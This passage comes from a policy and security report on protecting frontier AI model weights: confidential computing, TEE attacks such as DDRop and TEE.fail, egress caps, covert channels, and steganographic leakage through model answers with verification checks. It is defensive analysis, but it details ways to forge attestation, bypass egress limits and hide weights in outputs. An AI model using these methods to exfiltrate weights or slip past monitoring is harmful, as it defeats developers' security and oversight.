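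Under the draft SL5 rules, a technician without SenL-5 clearance would work beside a SenL-5 escort, with two authorized people present. If trays failed once an hour and each repair took 30 minutes, two authorized people would each spend 12 hours a day watching repairs. The technician could not bring a laptop to diagnose the fault, because RAND bans such devices near the weights at SL4 and above. At SL5, RAND also forbids connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production failure.

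The replacement tray would also face checks. The draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and for testing the security of a sample of accelerators before the developer accepts them. Each accelerator would carry an identity key from the factory, accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and authenticate itself to the other accelerators before exchanging data. These checks would stop a technician from swapping in a crude fake, but not malicious firmware that somebody at the manufacturer had signed.

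The draft has no specific rule for disposing of a failed tray, although it calls for tamper protection that may erase secrets when it detects an attack. RAND is stricter, requiring that information leaving an isolated network travel on easily destroyed devices with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed to store the weights. The limit for a one-terabyte model would be 10 gigabytes, but a single server drive often holds several terabytes. The developer would therefore probably have to remove the drives and destroy them on site, and perhaps destroy the entire tray if it could not be sure what data the other parts held. Sending a tray back for an ordinary warranty repair would be very hard to justify.

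### Whether the developer's own staff would be safer

A developer that takes over the site from its provider still needs technicians, guards and administrators, and it may be worse at managing them. RAND's SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. SL4 requires about 100, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state hackers, as well as experts who can find important unknown flaws. Hyperscalers already employ such people. RAND gives Google's Project Zero and Microsoft's Security Response Center as examples of places where the outside experts who should test a developer's defenses might have worked.

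RAND also says that small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms, while very well-resourced organizations benefit more from tailoring their own. This advice is about security tools, not hosting, but the reasoning partly applies to a developer that has never run a data center.

Redford and Kuan also say that in many companies, a few administrators gradually acquire access to almost everything. They argue that Amazon could remove its employees' access to customers' data without getting in the way of their work, because the employees have no business reason to see it. An AI developer's researchers do need to work with the model, so it is harder to keep them away from the weights.

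These are good reasons not to assume that a private site is safer. But size alone doesn't make a provider trustworthy, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture showed. Using a provider also gives attackers more people to try to recruit, because its staff are added to the developer's own researchers, who keep their access wherever the machines are. A small crew from the provider that works only at the developer's site, under vetting rules that both companies enforce, could offer a hyperscaler's experience with far fewer people to watch. At SL4, RAND's ban on third parties would still exclude that crew from the protected setup if they remained the provider's employees, unless the developer could persuade an auditor to treat them as its own.

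## Whether confidential computing can replace physical separation

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights after a machine has loaded them, when the customer's encryption keys no longer help. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the chip itself protects. The chip encrypts the area's memory or blocks access to it, and rejects requests from all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor and the operator's tools.

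A perfect TEE would make a very strong case for staying in a shared cloud. Another tenant who broke out of a virtual machine would find only encrypted data. So would a hacking group with forged tokens, a bribed engineer, a technician who stole a memory module, or a provider under a secret order to copy a running machine. The developer could rent accelerators from whichever company had them, in arrangement B or C, and skip the years it takes to build an isolated site. The TEE could also keep the developer's own administrators from reading the weights, which walls and guards can't do.

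### From measurement to output

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's, have a confidential mode that works with the processor's TEE. A developer that served a model this way would rely on six steps.

| Step | What happens | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
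| 1. Measure | The hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware and software as they load | The chip, its firmware and its manufacturer |
| 2. Sign | The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for | That nobody has copied such a key out of any chip the developer accepts |
| 3. Check | The developer's key server compares the signed statement with a list of approved configurations | The key server, the list, and the manufacturer's record of withdrawn keys |
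| 4. Release | The key server encrypts the weights' key so that only the approved TEE can open it | That the connection ends at the machine that signed the statement |
| 5. Decrypt | The TEE decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators | The memory protection in the processor and accelerators, and the links between them |
| 6. Run | The model answers requests, and only its answers leave | All the code that can touch the weights |

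The technology is attractive because the provider does not appear in the last column. But a signature proves only that the signer has the chip's key, so a thief who copies the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's.

The connection in step 4 is also hard to secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that protects most web traffic. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server, then divert the connection so that the client encrypted its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A key server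 with the same weakness could approve a genuine machine and send the weights' key to a thief. Attestation identifies a machine's software but not its location.

### RAND's conditions

RAND includes confidential computing in its SL4 list, "when available", and sets three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. And the TEE may run only audited, signed code, chosen in advance, that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

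When RAND wrote in 2024, accelerators did not meet the condition on physical attacks. The condition on keys, read literally, would rule out the key server in the table, because that server holds a copy of the key outside the TEE. But if each machine made its own key and never shared it, no other machine could load the same encrypted file, and every hardware failure would destroy a usable copy. A developer could probably meet the condition's intent by running the key server in a TEE as well. At SL5, RAND also bars any backup method for recovering keys, so a developer would have to plan carefully for failures.

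The condition on code may take the most work. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software, and it expects that developers would need a very large effort to secure or replace them. The condition also covers only inference. Researchers change training code often, and that code must be able to send out encrypted weights to save checkpoints. An attacker who could make it encrypt the weights with a key they knew would get a copy of the model they could read.

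The list requires both confidential computing and the separate room at SL4, so a developer apparently couldn't replace the room with confidential computing. RAND also wants four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest attackers have many unpublished flaws to use. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. A good TEE might count as one of those layers.

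### Accelerators that depend on their host

Confidential computing began on main processors, but a running model's weights are mostly in accelerator memory. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the H100, Nvidia's first accelerator with a confidential mode, shipped in 2023, and in 2025 Google announced a cloud service that used the mode.

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require the accelerator to be much more independent of the host, the server that feeds it. The accelerator would determine which parts of its memory the host could reach, and even an administrator with full control of the host could not change this. Data would arrive encrypted. The accelerator would cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data, and would encrypt the results before restoring access. A separate secure element would store the keys. Accelerators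 would encrypt everything they sent each other over links such as NVLink. Tamper protection would cover the computing cores and memory, where the weights have to be readable.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can undermine the protection of weights on an Nvidia chip. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. In January 2026, Nvidia announced its next generation, Vera Rubin, and promised confidential computing across a whole rack, including the main processors, the accelerators and the links between them. Nvidia also designs the main processor, Vera, so flaws in Intel and AMD chips would not directly affect the system. But one company would then be responsible for the whole chain of trust, and what Nvidia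 has promised falls short of the tamper protection that the draft requires.

A subtler gap is in the work the host gives the accelerator, which runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as copying a block of memory or multiplying two matrices. Even if each operation is signed and harmless by itself, a hostile host could arrange them in an order that moves the weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current implementations cannot prevent it. They list as an open question whether chips that meet all these requirements will be available in time.

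Encryption also takes time, and how much depends on the job. During inference, the weights stay in the accelerators' memory and little besides requests and answers crosses the link to the host, so encryption should slow it only modestly. In a large training run, the accelerators constantly exchange results. Encrypting that traffic could slow the run badly unless the chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt at the full speed of the links.

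### Attacks through the memory bus

Since October 2025, academic teams have shown that cheap equipment can defeat the TEEs on main processors. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. Memory encryption is supposed to make such a board useless by scrambling the data that passes through it.

The weakness comes from a trade-off between stronger encryption and protecting more memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. The server versions also lack freshness, a guarantee that the processor is reading the latest data and not an old copy.

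| Attack | Published | Memory type | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protected; also broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from a fully trusted SGX machine |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys; passed Nvidia's attestation without a TEE |
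| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that behaves normally while the server starts up and runs its checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads data without altering it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could install the attack's circuit board in the data center or in the supply chain. Extracting the attestation key took about 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

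The same researchers extended the method to current servers with TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They targeted a key that Intel's software uses to certify a machine. To sign something, the software fills a small table with precomputed numbers, then looks up a series of entries determined by successive pieces of the key. The entries are encrypted, but each entry's encrypted form stays the same, so the researchers could tell which entries the software picked and recover the key by observing a single signing operation.

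With that key, the team could sign false attestations for any machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran accelerator jobs without a TEE while passing Nvidia's checks. These attacks on attestation matter more for model weights than reading the main processor's memory. An accelerator's memory is normally in the same package as its processor, with no socket for an interposer, but a thief with a forged attestation doesn't need to open the accelerator. The thief could present an unprotected machine to the developer's key server as a protected one, receive the decryption key and use it on a stolen checkpoint.

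A thief could buy a server with a processor that the developer's key server accepts and extract its attestation key at home, so guards around the developer's own machines would not prevent this. The developer would have to give its key server a list of individual chips that it knows are in secure places, and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and say that several blockchain services were adopting lists or checks of a machine's location after the attack.

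### What the chip makers answered

Intel (2025) said that Battering RAM and WireTap were outside the scope of its protection, as it had stated of such attacks in 2021, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It said that an optional mode with a cryptographic integrity check, available on newer processors, gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advised customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that this later attack, which affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, did not change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

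Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, so a software update couldn't solve the underlying problem. Servers with these processors will remain vulnerable for as long as cloud companies use them.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) soon showed the limits of Intel's optional mode. The team includes a Google researcher and several people who worked on Battering RAM. Current memory blocks the redirection that Battering RAM used, so the DDRop board instead causes selected writes to be dropped. It creates a transmission error that makes the memory module discard the write command, then suppresses the module's error message. The processor receives no error and later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

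The team used this to attack the tables that control which memory each TDX virtual machine can reach. When Intel's trusted firmware tried to clear a new table, the board dropped those writes, leaving the attacker's prepared entries in place. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any address in memory. In one test, the team corrupted a victim virtual machine's settings until its debug mode turned on, and each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. They then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original settings, so the victim did not detect the attack.

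In another test, researchers gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. Intel's optional integrity mode prevents the attack on another customer's settings but not this forgery. The forgery may be the bigger danger for a developer that releases keys to machines that pass attestation.

The DDRop board takes minutes to install, and the attack then runs entirely in software, with no further physical access. The board runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The team has published the designs and code.

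### Why the building's operator matters

All these attacks require physical access to the server, and most also require control of its software. A cloud provider already has both, and its technicians open servers every day, whereas an outsider would have to obtain both if the server were in a developer's own guarded building. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker might get the access DDRop requires through technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery or legal orders.

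The chip makers' position makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, because that company can control who gets physical access to them. A cloud customer buys confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust the provider, yet the chips are secure only if the provider keeps attackers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of trusted execution environments (TEEs) must make sure they trust their cloud. A hyperscaler with good guards and cameras may well deserve that trust, but the developer is then relying on the provider's physical security.

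These attacks also can't be treated as a threat from states alone, because an SL3 attacker could easily afford the equipment, including the $159 board. A criminal group that recruited a technician would still have to do the hard part, which is to take control of the host's software and reach the developer's key server.

The evidence is limited because the researchers attacked servers they were allowed to use, and none of these attacks extracted a frontier model's weights. The working services that Chuang and colleagues broke were mainly blockchain systems, some of which let strangers supply the machines. A cloud region is much better guarded, but confidential computing is meant to protect against attackers whom the guards let in.

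### Attacks that need no visit

Three attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's TEEs with software alone, so even a perfectly guarded room would not have stopped them.

The first, in May, targeted attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root seed for the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware let the researchers run their own code on its built-in security processor, and weak access controls then let them read the seed from the chip's permanent storage. AMD ties attestation keys to firmware versions so that customers can reject outdated machines. But an attacker with the seed could sign as an up-to-date machine while running old, vulnerable firmware.

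*Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious host tampers with the way AMD chips route data internally. AMD's SEV-SNP depends on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the security processor sets up this table when the server starts. The host redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the protections are never in place. The hypervisor can then read or change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestations.

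The third attack, *SKYFALL*, also leaks data through the processor's cache. To save time, AMD's processors predict where data is in the cache from a short code computed from its address. Two addresses can share a code, so software that controls the host can pick an address that matches a protected one and recover data that a protected virtual machine left behind.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported the Mior and Skyfall attacks in November. Each requires control of the host. The provider has that control by default, and an intruder could gain it through a hypervisor flaw or the provider's management systems. The attacks therefore weaken the strongest argument for confidential computing, which is that an intruder who takes over the control plane still gets nothing.

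Intel's TDX has also been attacked. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists two attacks on it from 2024, along with HyperTheft, which extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. One line in a blog is weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows that researchers have targeted weights directly.

Manufacturers can fix many software flaws with updates, and a key server can refuse keys to machines that have not installed them. Together, these measures protect a developer much better than an ordinary virtual machine. Neither measure helps against a flaw that only the attacker knows, or when a stolen seed lets an old machine pass as a new one.

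### Devices that might do better

Some proposals for stronger hardware require more from chip makers than others. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI accelerators, the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware verifies that operations arrive in an approved order, which addresses composition attacks. Thiergart and colleagues call the approach promising. The design would make Intel's and AMD's flaws much less important, but a developer can't simply install it on the accelerators it already rents.

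A developer could also combine its operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them can leak weights, alone or together. Thiergart and colleagues note that this avoids waiting for the chip makers but may make the developer's own software more complicated. The approach suits inference, where the same operations repeat for months, better than research, where they change constantly. It does not protect against an attacker with physical access.

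The secure weight module would be a more thorough change. The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues describes it as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. RAND's proposed SL5 modules for serving models are of this kind. Because such a module would have only a few fixed functions, its owner would have far fewer harmful programs to prevent than the owner of an ordinary accelerator, which can run almost any program. RAND's other SL5 measures suggest that the module would have to meet demanding requirements. Engineers would formally verify the key hardware, and every inference would take the same time so that timing revealed no information.

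Experts want confidential computing and the secure weight module developed, but they may not consider them especially cost-effective. Gekker and colleagues ranked areas of work by both importance and cost-effectiveness, and neither technology made the top six for cost-effectiveness.

Other work aims to make better use of existing chips. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes much the same sequence as the table of six steps, with a key broker in place of the developer's key server. A machine first requests a single-use challenge from the broker. The signed statements from the processor, and from the accelerator where required, must include that challenge, so nobody can replay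 an old attestation.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the standard but skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks, so passing them does not show that any particular hardware is secure.

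Even a flawless version of the standard would depend on the underlying chips. Pogorelec points out that the standard cannot detect a stolen attestation key, and says OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks. The standard could still be useful inside a guarded room, because a developer needs an orderly way to decide which machines receive keys.

### A lock that still needs a room

On today's hardware, confidential computing should stop another customer who escapes from a virtual machine, a curious operator, and most criminals who work only over the network, because each would also need an exploitable flaw in the trusted execution environment (TEE). It is much less likely to stop a state that has taken over the provider's control plane. University researchers published several ways to bypass AMD's protection in one year, and an SL4 operation would have the resources to look for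 others. Someone with a few minutes at the server and control of its software can defeat it with published tools. It also gives no protection against the chip's manufacturer or a government that can direct the manufacturer.

A separate room and a TEE protect against different attacks. Guards can keep an interposer away from the server, but they can't see a remote engineer copying memory, which the TEE is designed to prevent. The developer can combine the two protections by limiting the list of approved chips to processors it has recorded in its own guarded room. If the key server releases keys only to those processors, a key stolen from a server elsewhere is useless. This would make arrangement D considerably safer, since an intruder in the provider's management systems would also have to break the TEE. The provider's connection would still conflict with RAND's SL4 ban on third parties.

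Better chips might weaken the case for guards, but not RAND's stated reason for a separate room, which is that electronic equipment gives off signals. The weights have to be readable inside the computing cores while the model runs, and the cores still give off signals when the memory around them is encrypted. A sealed, shielded module could in theory provide the same protection as the room in a box-sized space, though RAND would still keep the module in a separate room.

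## Limiting outgoing data while serving customers

An intruder who defeats the hardware protection and the control plane still has to get the weights off the site. If the outgoing connections are slow enough, sending out terabytes of weights takes years, and the intruder has to stay hidden the whole time. This defense, known as egress limiting, slows a state as much as a criminal, and it works even if nobody knows who broke in or which flaw they used.

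At least one developer limits outgoing data in a mild form. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" egress controls among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests a theft, which is closer to an alarm than to a fixed cap. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

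### What the published caps allow

RAND gives example caps on outgoing data at three security levels. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights should together take out less than 1 percent of the weights' size a year. This cap excludes customers because they use an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. At SL4, the cap is about 5 percent a year and covers every network connection of a protected setup, including the one to customers. Hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable must enforce it. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network in any form, including on drives. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires a hardware cap on what leaves a Weight Enclave, but each developer sets the limit.

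The table shows how long a thief would need to remove a one-terabyte model by using the entire allowance.

| Example cap | Data that may leave in a year | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, flexible research access: 1 percent a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4, all connections: 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, isolated network: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

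The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs to take at most a tenth as much data as the file contains. A thief could copy just four bits of each weight and still have a good model. Many models are also divided into "experts", parts that each handle some of the work, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for a dangerous model.

A thief may be able to compress a model more than tenfold. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that a thief can use compression that leaves a model unusable until someone retrains it. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank 16-fold and lost 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test, after retraining on about 0.01 percent as much text as its original training used. At that ratio, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 15 months under the SL4 cap. The paper suggests that larger models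 could shrink 100-fold or more, and at 100-fold the theft would take about ten weeks. But that estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work after that much compression.

For any model smaller than 12 terabytes, the SL5 cap is looser than the SL4 cap. RAND presumably relied on another SL5 rule, which requires several people to approve each transfer. The SL3 examples are also inconsistent. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month and limiting accounts to, say, 50. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. A developer would have to set much smaller quotas to stay under 1 percent.

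The SL4 cap causes the most trouble for a business. Five percent of one terabyte a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. RAND's example of a per-customer limit at SL3 is 100 tokens a second, so four customers at that speed would use up the whole site's allowance. If the developer sets the cap by the effective size, the allowance falls to 40 tokens a second. A one-megabyte image would take ten minutes even at the higher rate. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers, while the SL4 cap would let out only 137 megabytes a day.

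As RAND words it, the cap applies to each protected setup. RAND allows several setups but does not say whether their combined allowances should total 5 percent. If each can have its own 5 percent, an intruder who controlled 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the full terabyte in a year. If the effective size were 100 gigabytes, two sites would be enough. Reading the cap as a single total for all sites is safer, but 20 sites would then have to share 400 tokens a second.

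RAND says the right threshold needs more research, so a developer could argue for a higher one. At 10,000 tokens a second, a site would send out about 1.26 terabytes a year. A thief who captured all of that output could steal the full file in under ten months, or the effective 100 gigabytes in a month.

### Routes out of a data center

A cap on outgoing data works only if it covers every route out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists three network routes for stolen weights: the main networks for ordinary traffic, the management networks, and covert channels, which hide data in something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of messages. People can also carry drives out by hand, which is why the higher security levels require searches and escorts.

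Covert channels are slow, but the cap on outgoing data is also low. A channel of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years to leak a 70-gigabyte model. In one year it would leak about 20 gigabytes, which is 40 percent of what the SL4 cap allows for a one-terabyte model. A developer that enforced the cap perfectly on its cables could still lose a meaningful amount of data through covert channels.

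A cap on outgoing data also does little to protect encryption keys or research ideas, because they are small enough to fit under it. It doesn't stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's own machines either, though the intruder would lose access once somebody noticed.

### Why a shared region has no exit to narrow

A provider can't cap outgoing data for a whole region, because the region's links carry every customer's traffic. It can limit one customer's machines, but normally does so through settings in its network cards and switches. An intruder in the control plane could change those settings, but not the limit of a cable that can physically carry only 1.6 kilobytes a second.

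A thief might get around the limit without tampering with it, by renting machines in the same region, copying the weights to them over the internal network, and sending the weights out from there at full speed. A connection of 100 gigabits a second carries one terabyte in 80 seconds. A monitor on the region's outgoing links would record this as an ordinary customer sending a lot of data, which is common.

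Shared storage creates a similar gap. Cloud storage services commonly keep copies of a file in several buildings, and customers often add a copy in another region in case of disaster. Each copy of a checkpoint sends a full set of weights out of the building, just as a theft would. The developer would have to turn off this copying or exempt it from the cap, and a thief could use such an exemption to take the weights out.

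### What a dedicated cluster changes

With a dedicated cluster (arrangement C), the developer can draw a boundary around a known set of machines. It also has to keep its storage inside the boundary and send all outgoing data through one gateway. The boundary has to enclose the entire accelerator network because these networks have no points where an operator could inspect traffic or enforce rules, as the Foundation for American Innovation found.

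The provider's own connections are the hardest to limit. The management network and the monitoring feeds leave the cluster on separate cables, so a cap on outgoing data does little unless it covers them too. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey of ways to monitor a data center whose owner might cheat, likewise says that network taps have to intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators. The provider would have to route its management traffic through the developer's gateway or disconnect the management network.

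*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a possible design for such a gateway. Passive splitters copy the light in each optical fiber, so an outside party can check the traffic without trusting a processor in its path. The gateway removes signals hidden in message timing or packet headers. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is meant for inspectors verifying how someone else uses a cluster, but a developer that doesn't fully trust its cloud provider has much the same problem.

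A dedicated cluster with such a gateway could meet the SL4 cap in a building shared with other customers, though RAND's eavesdropping rule would still require a separate room. The cluster could then handle research and training, which need to send out little data, as long as the work stays in one place.

### Training across several sites

Developers sometimes spread a training run over several data centers because no single one has enough power or accelerators. The sites then have to exchange model updates. If each update is as large as the model, sending one for a one-terabyte model would take 20 years under the SL4 cap. Compressing it 100-fold would cut this to 73 days, but ordinary training exchanges updates far more often than that.

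Exempting an encrypted link between the developer's own sites could weaken the cap on outgoing data. The cap is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone judging which traffic is legitimate, and an intruder at one end of an exempt link could send the weights to a weaker site at the other. RAND's protected setup can be as large as a data center, so buildings on one campus might count as a single setup. It is harder to justify treating distant sites this way. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

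Their draft lets the sites exchange encrypted drives instead, which suits only training methods that need infrequent updates. RAND's rules might also prohibit these exchanges. One terabyte carried out each day comes to 30 terabytes a month, which is 600 times RAND's limit for an isolated network. The exchanges might be allowed if an auditor treated both sites as parts of the same network. A developer that wants the top security levels should therefore expect to train each model in one facility.

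### Copies in many clouds and regions

However, developers sell their models through several clouds and in many regions to be near customers, survive outages and use whatever accelerators are available. Each region needs its own copy of the weights, and stealing any one copy is enough. elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that each type of chip has a different security design, so the model is only as secure as the weakest chip or site holding a copy.

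Amazon Bedrock and similar services from Google and Microsoft sell other companies' models alongside their own. In these services, the cloud company usually runs the machines that hold the weights, so the developer can't install its own gateway or inspect the cables. The developer depends on the cloud company to keep its model separate from the rest of the service. That separation failed in the Vertex AI test described earlier, where one stolen credential exposed another deployment's model.

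Cloud services also start more copies of a model automatically when demand rises. RAND's SL3 rules don't allow this, because they require several people, including a senior executive such as the security chief, to approve each full copy. They also allow no more than 20 people to have the ability to make copies. A developer could approve a fixed number of copies in advance and let the service turn them on and off, but it would have to pay for enough machines to meet peak demand.

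The developer has to deliver copies of the weights from the training site to the sites that serve customers, but an SL4 cap rules out sending them over the network. Staff could carry them on encrypted drives, which is practical for a few large sites but slow and risky for dozens of regions that receive a new version every few weeks.

If a copy leaks, a forensic watermark (a hidden pattern in the weights) could help the developer trace it, but would not recover the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that such marks take few resources to add and are reasonably robust. If each region had a different mark, the one in the leaked copy would show which site to investigate.

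### Making the answers smaller

A developer can serve more customers under a cap by sending fewer bits for each answer. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the best-known version of this idea in 2024. An inner data center holds the valuable model, and an outer one serves customers. Both hold the same weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner site generates the answer and sends out only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. A word that the weaker model would have predicted anyway takes almost no data to send. The outer site then reconstructs the exact text.

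The table shows how much text the SL4 cap for a one-terabyte model could carry at different rates of compression.

| Method | Bits per token | Tokens per second under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 400 |
| Compression with a small model adapted to the topic | About 1.5 | About 8,500 |
| The level that Redwood Research's experiment beat | 1 | About 12,700 |
| Redwood Research's optimistic case | 0.1 | About 127,000 |

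The second row comes from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which tested compression on real chatbot conversations. Redwood Research ran its experiment on small models with no randomness in their answers. It thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the valuable model to write text that the weaker one can predict.

Demand still exceeds these large gains. Redwood Research cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or about 1.5 million tokens a second. If a tenth of that came from its best model, as Redwood Research assumed, one site serving all of it would exceed the cap 12-fold at 1 bit per token and come close to fitting at 0.1 bits. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since.

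Redwood Research assumed much bigger models. In its example, a 100-terabyte model writes a short book for every person on Earth, and the books total only a tenth of the model's size. The same books would be ten times the size of a one-terabyte model. Redwood Research gave the proposal a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defense. It also said no security expert had reviewed the analysis.

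Rinberg and colleagues went further with a method modeled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The frontier model inside replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to be sent, because the inner site can run an identical small model to generate the same ones. Under the SL4 cap, one site could help with more than 1,200 answers a second.

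The quality of the answers is much less impressive. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, and tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Of the questions that Opus could answer and Haiku could not, Haiku recovered 7.9 percent with ten bits from Opus and 6.5 percent without Opus, by answering its own questions. Opus could also consult the correct answers when it replied, which it could not do for a real customer. A customer who pays for a frontier model would therefore mostly be getting the small one. The researchers didn't test open-ended work such as writing or advice.

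### Checking answers for hidden weights

A thief who controls a serving site can't necessarily use its whole outgoing data allowance to steal weights, because customers still expect real answers. The thief could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through fake accounts. The theft takes longer if each answer can hide less data.

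Rinberg and colleagues proposed a check for this in 2025. The site records each request, its answer, and the seed number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, better-protected server reruns a random sample of the requests with the same seeds and compares the text. If the site hasn't altered the answers, the two versions should be almost the same, since only about 2 percent of tokens varied in the tests. Rechecking a finished answer is more efficient than generating it because the server can process all the words at once.

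In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the model's effective size is ten times smaller, the theft would take about 20 days, so checking is a weak defense by itself at a site with heavy traffic.

It is much more effective in combination with a cap. At 10,000 plain-text tokens a second, with checks that limit the hidden share to 0.5 percent, about 6 gigabytes of weights could leak in a year. Leaking an effective 100 gigabytes would take 16 years. The delay also increases the chance of catching the thief. If defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, a one-day theft succeeds 99 percent of the time and a 200-day theft about 13 percent.

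This combination looks like the most realistic way to serve a frontier model from a guarded site, but it would not satisfy RAND's SL4 wording, which covers all outgoing data. It also replaces a physical limit with one that depends on software. The checking server needs its own trusted copy of the model, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers it will sample. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and the researchers acknowledge that carefully chosen prompts might let more data through.

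### Separate sites and less protected models

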